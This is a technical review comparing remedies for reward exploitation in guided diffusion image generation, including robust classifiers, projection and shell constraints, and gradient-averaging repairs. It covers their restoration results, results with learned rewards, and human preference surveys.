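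| Share of pairs | 50% threshold | 60% threshold | 70% threshold | 80% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust classifier's image preferred | 61.5% | 51.0% | 35.0% | 21.5% |
| Ordinary classifier's image preferred | 31.5% | 28.5% | 13.5% | 8.5% |
| Neither preferred | 7.0% | 28.5% | 51.5% | 70.0% |

The figures for the 60% threshold add up to 108%, so at least one must be wrong. The error is most likely in the 28.5% for the ordinary classifier, because 20.5% would bring the total to 100% and fit the trend across that row.

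The robust classifier received 55.5% of the answers that picked a side and won 66% of the pairs that had a winner. Each pair was decided by a majority vote of about 18 people, so even a slight preference could count as a win. The share of pairs won is therefore usually further from 50% than the share of answers, and one study's share of pairs won shouldn't be compared with another's share of answers.

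The preference is unlikely to be due to chance. Kawar and colleagues report significance at the 95% level, and a stricter test that counts each pair once gives 123 wins to 63. But the typical difference was modest. At the 80% threshold, 70% of pairs had no preferred image, and the thresholds exclude raters who answered "same".

It is less clear whether the raters' preferences reflect realism or closeness to the class name. A rater who found the robust image more realistic but the ordinary image closer to the class name had to decide for themselves how to weigh the two. "Same" could mean that the images were equal on both counts or that each was better on one. The result could therefore reflect fewer artefacts, better recognition of the class, or some of each. The diffusion model already received the class label, so both images probably showed the right class in most cases and realism may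 have decided most answers, but the survey data are not enough to confirm this.

The survey also did not compare the classifiers at equal target reward. Each ran at the guidance strength that worked best for it in a sweep, 1 for the robust classifier and 0.5 for the ordinary one. At these settings the robust classifier had a slightly better FID, but its images were less varied, as stronger guidance tends to make them. A rater who sees one image per class can't notice lost variety, so part of the preference for the robust classifier could come from stronger effective guidance. Repeating the survey with the ordinary classifier at several strengths would test this.

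### Vote shares and pairwise choices

Some studies show images from many methods at once and count votes. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Jiang, Wen and Liu, 2026) steers a base model by exaggerating the difference between its predictions and those of a copy fine-tuned on human preferences. This method is called PGD, and a variant with two fine-tuned copies is called cPGD. Each of the 20 participants saw six images for each of 55 prompts, one from the base model and one from each of five preference methods. The order and letter labels changed with every question. Participants picked one to three images, considering prompt match, scene logic and aesthetics together.

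Jiang and colleagues define vote share as a method's votes divided by the total of 1,848 votes. But they calculated their published percentages by dividing by the 1,100 combinations of prompt and participant, so the percentages add up to 168%. The table gives both versions.

| Method | Votes | Share of decisions that picked it | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 208 | 18.9% | 11.3% |
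| MaPO | 197 | 17.9% | 10.7% |
| NPO | 256 | 23.3% | 13.9% |
| DPO | 324 | 29.5% | 17.5% |
| cPGD | 363 | 33.0% | 19.6% |
| PGD | 500 | 45.5% | 27.1% |

Both percentages have a lower chance level than a pairwise preference, where 50% means no difference. With six images and an average of 1.68 picks per decision, random picking would select each method in 28% of decisions and give it 16.7% of votes, so DPO did only slightly better than chance.

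The votes still give a rough pairwise win rate. PGD's lead of 176 votes over DPO is the number of decisions that picked PGD but not DPO, minus the number that picked DPO but not PGD. If all other decisions count as ties, PGD has a 58% win rate against DPO. Jiang and colleagues describe the same lead as a relative improvement of 54.2%, which makes it sound much larger. The win rate for cPGD against DPO is only 51.8%, too close to 50% to mean much with 55 prompts.

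They also warn that this format may slightly exaggerate PGD's margin and understate cPGD's advantage over DPO. When several images are acceptable, they say, raters tend to favour the most distinctive one over the one that best fits the prompt. Strong reward guidance often produces distinctive images, so raters choosing from a panel of six could favour the exaggeration that a remedy is supposed to remove. Pairwise choices may not eliminate this bias, but the comparison between two methods then doesn't depend on which others are shown.

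*Guided Trajectory Optimization with Sparse Scaling for Test-Time Diffusion* (2026) shows how the number of options changes the apparent margin. On the FLUX model, its search method got 39.75% of votes in a four-way choice, and a competitor called FK got 25.25%. On Qwen-Image, where raters chose between only those two methods, the split was 59.5% to 40.5%. The reported margins of 14.5 and 19 points make the win on Qwen-Image look larger. But among FLUX votes for either of these two methods, the split was 61% to 39%, about the same as on Qwen-Image. Raters were asked only which image best fit the prompt, so their votes provide little evidence about realism.

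### Ratings of the other remedies

There appear to be few, if any, published human ratings of projection or shell constraints applied to a reward gradient. It is less clear whether anyone has collected ratings of reward ensembles used during sampling.

The nearest evidence on projection comes from classifier-free guidance, which uses no reward model. *Stochastic Self-Guidance for Training-Free Enhancement of Diffusion Models* (2025) asked 14 experts in computer vision and generative AI to choose among five methods, including APG, which projects the guidance update. The paper's own method got 32.5% of the votes for preserving detail, and plain classifier-free guidance came second with 18.3%, so these raters didn't favour APG over the unprojected version on detail. This is weak evidence about projection in general, let alone about projecting a reward model's gradient, because only 14 people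 chose among five methods and APG was a competitor in someone else's study.

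## Comparisons of projection and shell constraints

The evidence for projection and shell constraints comes from automated metrics, mostly on image restoration, with no human ratings. In the broadest side-by-side comparison, shell methods usually beat unconstrained guidance, while MPGD, the main projection method, beat it only when the sampler took few steps. But restoration offers little opportunity for reward exploitation. The few experiments with learned rewards suggest that a shell constraint does not stop guidance from damaging features the reward does not measure.

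### How the constraints work

Liao and colleagues, who ran the broadest comparison, test unconstrained guidance as DPS in restoration tasks and as FreeDoM in tasks with a learned reward.

MPGD, short for manifold preserving guided diffusion, edits the clean estimate instead of the noisy state:

1. The sampler computes the clean estimate and takes the reward gradient with respect to that estimate, without backpropagating through the diffusion network.
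2. Optionally, an autoencoder (a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it) filters the gradient and removes changes that lead away from realistic images.
3. The sampler multiplies the result by the guidance strength and adds it to the clean estimate.
4. It works out what noise would link the edited estimate to the current noisy state, then takes an ordinary step with both.

The last step is called re-noising. By direct calculation, with the noise level that Liao and colleagues use, changing the clean estimate by $\Delta$ moves the next state by $\kappa_t\Delta$, where

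$$\kappa_t = \frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\big(1-\bar\alpha_t/\bar\alpha_{t-1}\big)}{1-\bar\alpha_t}$$

*How to Guide Your Flow* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) similarly shows that re-noising amounts to a change in guidance strength. A sampler that takes 100 steps instead of 1,000 removes about ten times as much noise per step, so $\kappa_t$ is about ten times larger. MPGD's total push therefore stays roughly constant when the number of steps changes. DPS with a fixed strength lacks this adjustment, so its total push falls by about a factor of ten.

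Shell methods rely on the fact that a Gaussian noise vector in $n$ dimensions, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each, has a length close to $\sqrt{n}\,\sigma$. For a 256×256 colour image, $n$ is 196,608, so the length is about $443\sigma$ and varies by only about $0.7\sigma$. Ordinary steps therefore land in a thin shell around the predicted mean, and adding a large gradient pushes the state out of it.

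DSG, which Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Guidance with Spherical Gaussian Constraint for Conditional Diffusion*, introduced, fixes the radius at exactly $\sqrt n\,\sigma_t$. It blends the random noise $z$ with the direction of the reward gradient $g$, then rescales the blend to that length:

$$x_{t-1} = \mu_t + \sqrt n\,\sigma_t\,\frac{d}{\|d\|}, \qquad d = (1-w)\,\sigma_t z + w\,\sqrt n\,\sigma_t\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}$$

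The weight $w$ is DSG's guidance strength. At 0 the step is random, and at 1 it goes straight along the gradient. Yang and colleagues recommend values between 0.05 and 0.2.

DiffRGD keeps the shell but searches along its surface:

1. The sampler draws a random radius from the distribution that Gaussian noise would have, and a random direction. Together they give an ordinary unguided step.
2. It computes the reward gradient at that new point and removes the part that points towards or away from the predicted mean.
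3. It moves along what remains, then rescales the result to the same radius.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, three times in total.

Liao and colleagues prove that, for a smooth enough reward and a small enough strength, this search approaches a point where no small move along the sphere raises the reward. The theorem covers how well the method optimises the reward but not whether the images look real.

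ADMMDiff, another method in the comparison, uses no shell constraint. It keeps two copies of the noisy state, one that follows the diffusion model and one that follows the reward, and uses a penalty to pull them together. It takes about 46 seconds per image in the learned-reward tasks, nearly three times as long as DiffRGD.

### What a shell leaves free

A shell constraint fixes the length of a step but not its direction. For example, DSG with $w = 0.1$ on a 256×256 image takes a step whose length is typical of Gaussian noise. But the noise is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so the rescaled step has a component of about $49\sigma$ along the gradient, whereas ordinary Gaussian noise would stay within $2\sigma$ of zero in that direction 95% of the time.

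At this strength, the rescaling shrinks the random part of the step by only 0.6%, so DSG is nearly the same as unconstrained guidance with a push of fixed length. Much of its advantage over DPS may therefore come from standardising the length of the gradient, which saves the user from tuning the strength for each reward. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *One Step Further with Monte-Carlo Sampler to Guide Diffusion Better*. Their method, ABMS, uses DSG's radius to set the length of the push, but adds the push to the noise without rescaling the sum. They report that with a single random sample per step, its curve of FID against fit to the measurement looked similar to DSG's.

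The shell matters more when guidance is very strong. Yang and colleagues raised the DPS step size to 100 times its usual value, projected each step back onto the sphere, and reported no artefacts. They give only example pictures as evidence, with no measurements.

The difference between DSG's fixed radius and DiffRGD's random one is probably unimportant, because the random radius varies by only about 0.16%. Either of two other differences seems a likelier reason for DiffRGD's better results. DiffRGD computes three gradients per guided step, each at an updated point. Its push also shrinks as the gradient shrinks, whereas DSG pushes at full length even when the image already satisfies the reward. An experiment that changed only the radius would show whether the radius matters.

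Keeping each step on the shell also doesn't prevent drift over the whole run. Liao and colleagues measured the squared distance between the noisy state and the scaled clean image, normalised so that it averages 1 under ordinary noising. With 20 of 100 steps left, it was 1.80 for DPS and 1.37 for DiffRGD. DiffRGD drifted less than DPS, but it still drifted even though each of its steps had the correct radius.

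One likely reason is that the centre of the shell, the predicted mean, moves with the clean estimate. Lee and Lee showed that this estimate is least reliable at high noise in networks that predict the noise, and the shell constraint does not correct a bad prediction. Liao and colleagues list this dependence on the predicted mean as a limitation of DSG, ADMMDiff and DiffRGD.

For exploitation, this suggests that a shell should help with damage caused by overly long steps, such as a noisy state unlike any the network saw in training. It should help much less with an adversarial gradient, which can push consistently towards high-scoring texture without exceeding the permitted length. Projection should work better against texture if the autoencoder is good enough. Neither constraint is likely to stop on-manifold exploitation.

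### Restoration results

Liao and colleagues reran every baseline, using published settings where they could find them and otherwise the settings that worked best. In the main restoration comparison, each method repaired 150 damaged face photographs from the FFHQ dataset in 1,000 steps. The tasks were inpainting with 70% of the pixels missing, super-resolution of images reduced fourfold, and removing two different kinds of blur. PSNR measures how closely the result matches the original pixel by pixel, and higher is better.

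| Task and measure | DPS | MPGD | DSG | ADMMDiff | DiffRGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inpainting, FID | 42.68 | 68.24 | 36.30 | 29.52 | 21.88 |
| Inpainting, PSNR | 30.44 | 27.51 | 31.03 | 32.38 | 34.04 |
| Super-resolution, FID | 80.05 | 101.50 | 74.67 | 96.69 | 63.94 |
| Super-resolution, PSNR | 26.03 | 24.40 | 26.71 | 26.48 | 27.77 |
| Gaussian deblurring, FID | 69.38 | 95.12 | 75.85 | 79.30 | 63.83 |
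| Gaussian deblurring, PSNR | 25.88 | 24.07 | 27.45 | 26.57 | 26.80 |
| Motion deblurring, FID | 80.75 | 106.99 | 87.96 | 72.92 | 72.26 |
| Motion deblurring, PSNR | 24.47 | 23.15 | 26.80 | 27.26 | 25.84 |

MPGD is the worst method in every row. DiffRGD beats DPS in every row, which is good evidence that it improves on DPS at the settings tested, though it took about 44% longer per image. DSG's results are more mixed. On both deblurring tasks, it gets closer to the original photograph than DPS but has a worse FID. Stronger guidance could produce the same pattern without a shell constraint.

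MPGD's poor showing depends on the number of steps. The table below compares the inpainting PSNR of MPGD and DPS.

| Inpainting test | DPS | MPGD |
|---|---|---|
| FFHQ, 1,000 steps | 30.44 | 27.51 |
| FFHQ, 100 steps | 26.09 | 28.13 |
| ImageNet, 100 steps | 23.24 | 26.15 |

MPGD's score hardly changes between 1,000 and 100 steps on FFHQ, while DPS loses more than 4 points. The calculation of $\kappa_t$ predicts this. For FFHQ, Liao and colleagues list a DPS strength of 1 at both step counts, so DPS had far less total guidance in the shorter run.

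Two other papers got better results from DPS at 100 steps. Yang and colleagues multiplied its step size by ten and reached an inpainting PSNR of 27.73 with about 92% of pixels missing. Ren and colleagues copied those test conditions on ImageNet and reported 27.56 for DPS. MPGD scored lower, at 26.15, on an easier task with 70% of pixels missing. The papers used different images, so these comparisons are rough, but they suggest that MPGD's advantage at 100 steps has more to do with a weakly guided baseline than with projection.

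In these timings, MPGD was also barely faster than DPS, even though it skips backpropagation through the diffusion network, which should save time. At 1,000 steps, MPGD took 22.3 seconds per image and DPS took 22.4.

DSG did better in its original paper than in the rerun. On 1,000 FFHQ images, Yang and colleagues found that adding the shell constraint to DPS lowered FID from 21.19 to 15.77 for inpainting, from 39.35 to 30.30 for super-resolution and from 44.05 to 28.22 for Gaussian deblurring. In the rerun, adding it also lowered FID for inpainting and super-resolution, but raised it for Gaussian deblurring.

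The number of images probably doesn't explain the reversal, because LPIPS, which averages a distance over individual images, reverses too. DSG improved LPIPS on Gaussian deblurring from 0.257 to 0.208 in the original paper but worsened it from 0.237 to 0.259 in the rerun. Both papers applied DSG at every fifth step with $w = 0.2$ and used almost identical blurs. The remaining possible explanations are the choice of images and details of the code, which Liao and colleagues rewrote for all the methods.

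Yang and colleagues' strongest result is for short runs. At 20 steps, with the DPS step size multiplied by 20, inpainting PSNR was 12.08 for DPS and 27.53 with the shell constraint (DSG). DSG's advantage over a retuned DPS was 3.2 points at 100 steps and grew as the number of steps fell. The DSG results at 20 steps are identical for super-resolution and deblurring, so one of those rows is probably a copying error.

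### Why restoration says little about exploitation

In restoration, the sampler applies the known damage to its clean estimate, and the reward measures how closely the result matches the damaged photograph. This reward contains no neural network, so its gradient cannot lead to adversarial patterns. The original photograph also gets a nearly perfect reward, so a high score is compatible with a realistic image.

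Restoration can still go wrong, because many different faces can match the same 30% of a photograph's pixels, and strong guidance can reproduce the noise in the measurement. These problems differ from a preference model rewarding texture noise. Huang and colleagues make a similar argument about their own experiments, where stopping the guidance early helped consistently with learned preference rewards but helped restoration mainly when the sampler took few steps.

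### Results with learned rewards

Liao and colleagues also steered face generation with three neural networks. One labels regions of the face, one extracts a sketch, and one, ArcFace, recognises identities. Each task used 150 images from the CelebA-HQ dataset and 100 steps, and none included MPGD.

| Task and measure | FreeDoM | DSG | ADMMDiff | DiffRGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, mIoU (higher is better) | 0.622 | 0.750 | 0.758 | 0.804 |
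| Segmentation, FID | 156.02 | 117.48 | 101.86 | 96.10 |
| Sketch, distance (lower is better) | 30.85 | 21.36 | 30.82 | 19.48 |
| Sketch, FID | 101.90 | 107.00 | 97.52 | 87.82 |
| Identity, distance (lower is better) | 0.557 | 0.340 | 0.346 | 0.303 |
| Identity, FID | 127.05 | 95.27 | 100.81 | 93.80 |

The match scores appear to come from the steering networks, so only the realism measures provide a check on exploitation.

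The sketch guidance results show why the match score and FID need to be read together. DSG matches the sketch much better than FreeDoM (21.36 against 30.85), but its FID is 5 points worse and its KID is also worse (0.024 against 0.017). These two results could lie on the same reward–realism curve. Checking this would require testing DSG with weaker guidance or FreeDoM with stronger guidance.

On segmentation and identity, DSG beats FreeDoM on both FID and match to the condition. This is fairly good evidence for DSG if FreeDoM's FID gets worse as its guidance gets stronger, because FreeDoM then could not match the condition as well as DSG does without falling further behind on FID. The exception would be if FreeDoM's guidance was already so strong that it was hurting the match.

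A few pairs in the table have nearly equal match scores, so they are close to matched-reward comparisons. On segmentation, ADMMDiff and DSG differ by only 0.008 in mIoU, and ADMMDiff's FID is about 16 points better, though its KID is slightly worse (0.031 against 0.028). On identity, their match scores are again almost equal, and DSG's FID is 5.5 points better. So a method without a shell can do about as well as one with a shell, although ADMMDiff takes roughly ten times as long. DiffRGD has the best scores in every row, and it also does better than DSG at equal mIoU in its strength sweep, described earlier.

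The size of these gains depends heavily on the test conditions. With identity guidance on 1,000 images, Yang and colleagues found that adding DSG's shell to FreeDoM improved the distance from 0.545 to 0.371 and FID from 39.61 to 34.29, a gain of about 5 points. The rerun, which used 150 images, has a similar distance for FreeDoM, 0.557, but an FID of 127.05, and DSG's FID advantage is 32 points. The bias from the smaller sample accounts for much of the difference in the raw FID values and may also have widened the gap between the methods.

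### Guiding one feature and watching another

Ren and colleagues tested more directly whether a shell controls the direction of guidance. Their diffusion model generates a given Chinese character in a given person's writing style. They steered it with the gradient of a classifier that recognises characters, which should not affect the style. They then used a second classifier, not used for steering, to check whether the style was preserved.

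| Method and guidance scale | Character recognised | Style recognised |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.827 | 0.899 |
| DSG, 0.01 | 0.927 | 0.543 |
| DSG, 0.1 | 0.998 | 0.534 |
| DSG, 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.166 |
| ABMS, 0.01 | 0.981 | 0.888 |
| ABMS, 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.878 |
| ABMS, 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.756 |

With DSG, even the weakest guidance cut the style score from 0.899 to 0.543. The characters tended to have connected strokes whatever the target style. The steps all had the correct length, so the loss of style must come from the direction of the gradient. The output still looks like handwriting, so the failure is closer to on-manifold damage than to artefacts.

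ABMS improves the gradient estimate by drawing several possible next states at each step (three in this test), computing a clean estimate from each, and differentiating their average loss. At a scale of 0.1, ABMS and DSG have almost the same character score, but ABMS has a style score of 0.878, compared with 0.534 for DSG. This is close to a matched-reward comparison, and it suggests that improving the gradient can preserve features that limiting step length does not. However, ABMS needs extra network passes, and DSG had no matching increase in computation.

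Stronger guidance can also hurt ABMS. Raising its scale from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the style score to 0.756 without improving the character score, which stayed at 0.999.

The same paper compares the methods on molecules at similar levels of realism. Ren and colleagues adjusted the guidance of DSG and ABMS until the stability of the generated molecules was better than that of EEGSDE, an older guidance method, or within 2% of it. They then used a separate predictor to measure how far each molecule's properties were from the requested values. DSG had a smaller error than EEGSDE on five of six properties, and ABMS had a smaller error than DSG on all six, by 1% to 8%. EEGSDE and DSG also compute their gradients differently, so the gain over EEGSDE isn't due to the shell alone.

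### Projection without an autoencoder

Huang and colleagues argue that backpropagating through a good enough sampler already performs a projection. They use a flow map, a network trained to go from a noisy state to a finished image in one pass. Because its outputs stay on the manifold of realistic images, small changes to its input can only move the output along that manifold. Backpropagating through it therefore discards the part of the reward gradient perpendicular to the manifold. The result is exact if the images lie exactly on a smooth manifold, and approximate otherwise.

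DPS backpropagates through the diffusion network, which Huang and colleagues show is a rough, one-step version of the same projection. MPGD skips this step and relies on its autoencoder, which Liao and colleagues describe as a possible source of bias. DPS, the "unconstrained" baseline, may therefore have had the better projection in some of the tests that MPGD lost.

Huang and colleagues tested two versions of their method, FMRG, one that backpropagates through the flow map and one that applies the reward gradient directly. On inpainting, the direct version had the better FID, at 35.15 against 43.99 on faces and 24.73 against 31.20 on dogs. When they steered with a combination of four learned rewards (ImageReward, HPSv2, PickScore and CLIP), the version with backpropagation did better, scoring 0.800 against 0.766 on GenEval, which was not used for steering. Both versions used 100 network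 evaluations in that comparison.

The reversal is fairly good evidence that restoration results are a poor guide to how much projection helps with learned rewards. It does not show how much projection improves the look of an image, because GenEval does not measure this. Huang and colleagues' example pictures suggest that the direct version reaches a higher reward but has artefacts, and stronger guidance would have the same effects.

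Projection also didn't remove the need to limit guidance. Huang and colleagues found that, at every compute budget, preference rewards gave better GenEval scores when guidance stopped a quarter of the way through sampling. Guidance throughout the run caused artefacts from over-optimisation.

There is less evidence on MPGD itself with learned rewards. Liao and colleagues steered Stable Diffusion 1.5 towards the style of a painting, using 100 combinations of style and prompt. MPGD's style distance was 6.018, compared with 6.348 for FreeDoM, 5.151 for DSG and 4.848 for DiffRGD, and all four had almost the same scores for matching the prompt. The test didn't measure realism, so it can't show whether the projection kept the images realistic.

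Shell constraints don't work on many newer models without modification. Liao and colleagues note that DiffRGD does not apply directly to deterministic samplers or to flow matching, the approach behind models such as FLUX. Without random noise, $\sigma_t$ is zero and the shell shrinks to a single point. To run ABMS on Stable Diffusion 3.5, a flow matching model, Ren and colleagues had to switch to a sampler that adds noise at each step.

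## Comparisons of robust rewards

Projection and shell constraints take the reward model's gradient as given. A robust reward changes the gradient itself, because the reward model is trained so that small, invisible changes to the image have little effect on its score. Most published tests use image classifiers as the reward. In these tests, robust training helps a little at ordinary guidance strengths and more at high ones. A fix that needs no retraining can match a classifier trained on noisy images.

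### What adversarial training does

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a small loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a small loss on the worst nearby version of each image. Ganz and Elad (2021), in *BIGRoC*, write this as a min–max problem:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{x,y}\; \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\; \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the classifier, $\ell$ is its loss, $\delta$ is a change to the image and $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed. The inner maximisation has no exact solution in practice, so training approximates it with a short attack:

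1. The attack computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
2. It moves the image a small step in that direction. If the total change is now longer than $\epsilon$, it shrinks the change back to $\epsilon$.
3. It repeats these two steps, often about seven times.
4. The training step then updates the weights to classify the attacked image correctly.

For a small $\epsilon$, the worst-case loss is roughly $\ell + \epsilon\|\nabla_x \ell\|$, so adversarial training acts like ordinary training with a penalty on large gradients.

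The penalty affects which features the classifier relies on. Suppose, for example, that thousands of pixel patterns each average +0.1 in photographs of finches and −0.1 in other photographs. Together they identify finches very well, though each is nearly useless alone. An attacker who can shift every pattern by 0.2 can reverse all of their averages. The classifier then has to rely on features whose averages lie more than 0.2 either side of zero, such as the shape of the beak, so following its gradient changes the beak.

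This is an intuition rather than a proof, and the evidence for it is mostly visual. Ganz and Elad pushed images towards a target class and got recognisable features from an adversarially trained classifier but not from an ordinary one. Shen and colleagues got the same result with their birds. Researchers call this property of adversarially trained classifiers "perceptually aligned gradients".

Kawar and colleagues also offer a proof that ordinary training leaves the gradients undetermined. Adding the same function $g(x)$ to the score of every class changes the gradients of the scores, but not the loss or the accuracy. The proof doesn't apply to guidance, which follows the gradient of the log-probability, because $g(x)$ cancels out there too. A better argument is that training controls the predicted probabilities at the training images, but has much less control over how they change in directions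 along which those images don't vary. Training on noisy images adds variation in some of those directions, though it protects least at low noise.

Robust classifiers are usually less accurate on clean images because they don't use weak patterns that would help there. This may not matter much when the user has already chosen the class, but it could matter for closely related bird species, which may differ only in those patterns. Kawar and colleagues give no accuracy figure for their classifier.

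Training also takes more computation. Ordinary classifier guidance needs a classifier that works on noisy images, so Kawar and colleagues couldn't use an existing robust classifier and trained one from scratch. They added a random level of noise to each training image, then attacked the noisy result. They stopped each attack as soon as it fooled the classifier, since a full attack on a very noisy image can be too hard for a classifier early in training. Each update includes up to seven attack steps, so it needs up to about eight gradient computations instead of one.

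### Robust guidance on ImageNet

Kawar and colleagues guided a class-conditional ImageNet model at 128×128 pixels, using 250 of its 1,000 denoising steps. They compared their classifier with the one from *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, which has the same architecture and was also trained on noisy images, but without adversarial attacks. They generated 50,000 images for each condition, 50 per class.

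| Measure | No guidance | Ordinary classifier, strength 0.5 | Robust classifier, strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 5.91 | 2.97 | 2.85 |
| Precision | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Recall | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Guidance with an ordinary classifier lowered FID by 2.94, and using a robust classifier lowered it by another 0.12. Small-sample bias probably doesn't explain the extra gain. That bias averaged 0.63 at 50,000 images in Chen and colleagues' tests, so it would have to differ by about a fifth between the two classifiers to account for the 0.12. But 0.12 is a small improvement for a classifier that takes several times as much computation to train.

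FID might understate the benefit of the robust classifier. Kawar and colleagues cite an earlier suggestion that guidance with an ordinary classifier resembles an adversarial attack on Inception, the network used to compute FID. If so, some of the ordinary classifier's improvement in FID was not visible in the images. Their human survey, which favoured the robust classifier, is consistent with this.

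The table compares the classifiers, each at its own best guidance strength. Kawar and colleagues also varied the strength for both and reported precision and recall at each setting.

| Strength | Ordinary: precision | Ordinary: recall | Robust: precision | Robust: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
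| 2 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.89 | 0.39 |

At a precision of 0.77 the two classifiers are nearly tied, with recall of 0.59 and 0.60. At 0.82, the ordinary classifier's recall is about 0.50 by interpolation, and the robust one's is 0.56. At 0.86, the ordinary classifier has a recall of 0.37 and the robust one 0.47. So the robust classifier keeps more variety at the same precision, and its advantage grows as the guidance gets stronger. Weakening the ordinary classifier's guidance cannot reproduce this result. This is the paper's best evidence that robustness improves the trade-off, although neither precision nor recall is the target reward and both depend on the feature network.

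The only sweep of FID uses CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 images, with 10,000 samples per setting.

| Strength | Ordinary classifier, FID | Robust classifier, FID |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.67 | 7.67 |
| 0.0625 | 7.65 | 7.62 |
| 0.125 | 7.62 | 7.58 |
| 0.25 | 7.65 | 7.60 |
| 0.5 | 7.87 | 7.79 |

Both FID curves reach their minimum at guidance strength 0.125, and at 0.5 both are worse than no guidance. The robust curve is lower throughout, but only by 0.03 to 0.08. Kawar and colleagues also chose this robust classifier from 15 training configurations because it had the best FID at strength 0.25. The 15 scores ranged from 7.60 to 7.67, a spread about as wide as the largest gap between the curves. Twelve of them beat the ordinary classifier's 7.65, so there is probably a small real effect, but its size is hard to estimate from the CIFAR-10 results.

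### Refining finished images

*BIGRoC* tests the classifier's gradient without a sampler. Ganz and Elad, who also worked on the robust guidance paper, take a finished image and run a few attack steps that raise the probability of its intended class while keeping the total change small. No denoising follows that could correct a bad step, so the result depends more directly on the gradient.

They refined 50,000 images that ordinary classifier guidance had produced, which had an FID of 2.97. Refining them with an ordinary ResNet-50 worsened the FID to 3.19. The noise-trained classifier that had guided the sampler improved it to 2.77, and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 improved it to 2.53.

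The ranking fits the theory, but the size of the robust classifier's lead is doubtful. Another table in the same paper gives an FID of 2.75 for what looks like the same refinement. With that figure, the lead over the noise-trained classifier shrinks from 0.24 to 0.02. All three classifiers also seem to have used the same refinement settings, and the ordinary ResNet-50 might have done less harm with a smaller change.

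A second experiment gives cleaner evidence because it varied only the attack size $\epsilon$ used to train the classifier. Ganz and Elad refined CIFAR-10 images from an older type of generator, which had an FID of 22.32. Refinement lowered FID to 19.71 with no adversarial training, 18.79 with $\epsilon = 0.25$, 16.28 with 0.5 and 15.87 with 1. Even the ordinary classifier helped, and each increase in $\epsilon$ improved the result further. The starting images were poor, so they had more room for improvement than images from a good diffusion model would.

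In a survey of 100 image pairs, raters preferred the refined image in 56% of answers, preferred the original in 19% and saw no difference in the rest. Ganz and Elad note that refinement produces sharper images with more contrast, which raters may like for their own sake. The survey did not include images refined by an ordinary classifier, so it can't show that robustness caused the preference.

### Stabilising an ordinary classifier

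In the next two papers, a "robust" classifier is one trained on noisy images, without adversarial attacks. It is equivalent to Kawar and colleagues' ordinary classifier. Both papers compare it with a classifier trained only on clean images, so this report calls the two "noise-trained" and "clean-trained" to avoid confusion.

Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues (2024) made a synthetic dataset of four kinds of sports ball on white backgrounds for *GradCheck*. Their clean-trained classifier was 99.2% accurate on clean images but only 26.7% accurate on noisy ones, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The noise-trained classifier was 64.1% accurate on noisy images and still above 99% on clean ones, so noise training did not noticeably reduce accuracy on clean images in this easy task.

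Vaeth and colleagues then steered a diffusion model towards images of baseballs and measured how similar the guidance direction was from one step to the next. Successive directions were similar for the noise-trained classifier but almost perpendicular for the clean-trained one, as random directions would be. They also rescaled every gradient to a standard length, so useless gradients had as much weight as useful ones.

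One repair computes the class probability on the clean estimate instead of the noisy state. The other passes the gradients through ADAM, a standard optimiser that averages recent gradients and divides by their typical size. The table shows FID against real baseballs and the share of samples classified as baseballs.

| Repair | Noise-trained: FID | Noise-trained: accuracy | Clean-trained: FID | Clean-trained: accuracy |
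|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 97% | 126.5 | 16% |
| Clean estimate | 38.1 | 81% | 103.3 | 39% |
| ADAM | 26.6 | 92% | 127.5 | 16% |
| Both | 34.5 | 78% | 24.3 | 86% |

Without repairs, the clean-trained classifier failed completely. With both repairs, it did about as well as the noise-trained one. ADAM alone made the gradient direction steadier but left FID and accuracy almost unchanged, so a steady gradient doesn't help unless it also points in a useful direction. The same repairs made the noise-trained classifier worse.

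Only the large gaps in this table mean much. Each cell uses 64 images, far too few for a reliable FID, and accuracy was measured with the same classifier that steered the images. Vaeth and colleagues used a single guidance strength, chosen because it suited the unrepaired noise-trained classifier, which may partly explain why the repairs seemed to hurt that classifier.

In *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025) followed up with full sweeps of guidance strength and 50,176 images per setting. They steered a face model towards the label "female" on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, at 64×64 pixels. Besides ADAM, they tried a plain running average, in which each step's guidance is 99% of the previous average plus 1% of the new gradient.

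They measured FID against all the faces and a class FID (cFID) against only the female ones. The sweeps show where each method starts to fail:

- With the noise-trained classifier, overall FID rises steadily with strength, as it should when the sampler produces only one class. Class FID falls until a strength of about 40 and then rises, which indicates damage.
- The clean-trained classifier without repairs fails to produce usable samples.
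- With the clean estimate, with or without the running average, overall FID rises as more samples reach the target class, then levels off. It rises again only above a strength of about 500.
- With the clean estimate and ADAM, overall FID rises faster than with the noise-trained classifier.

The clean estimate with the running average, at a strength of 150, gave the best class FID of any setup, 13.9. It beat the noise-trained classifier at every strength tested. This is much stronger evidence than the 2024 result because the sweep covers a range of strengths for both. The same strength means a different push with each classifier, so the turning points of 40 and 500 do not show that the repaired classifier tolerates twelve times as much guidance.

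The levelling off may occur because guidance follows the gradient of the log-probability, which approaches zero as the classifier's confidence rises. Once the classifier assigns a probability near one to a face being female, a higher strength multiplies a gradient that is already close to zero.

Vaeth and colleagues attribute the success partly to more stable gradients, and report that the running average makes the clean-trained classifier's gradients about as stable as the noise-trained one's over the less noisy half of the process. But they measure stability by comparing the guidance at neighbouring noise levels, so an average that moves by only 1% per step will appear stable regardless of the underlying gradients.

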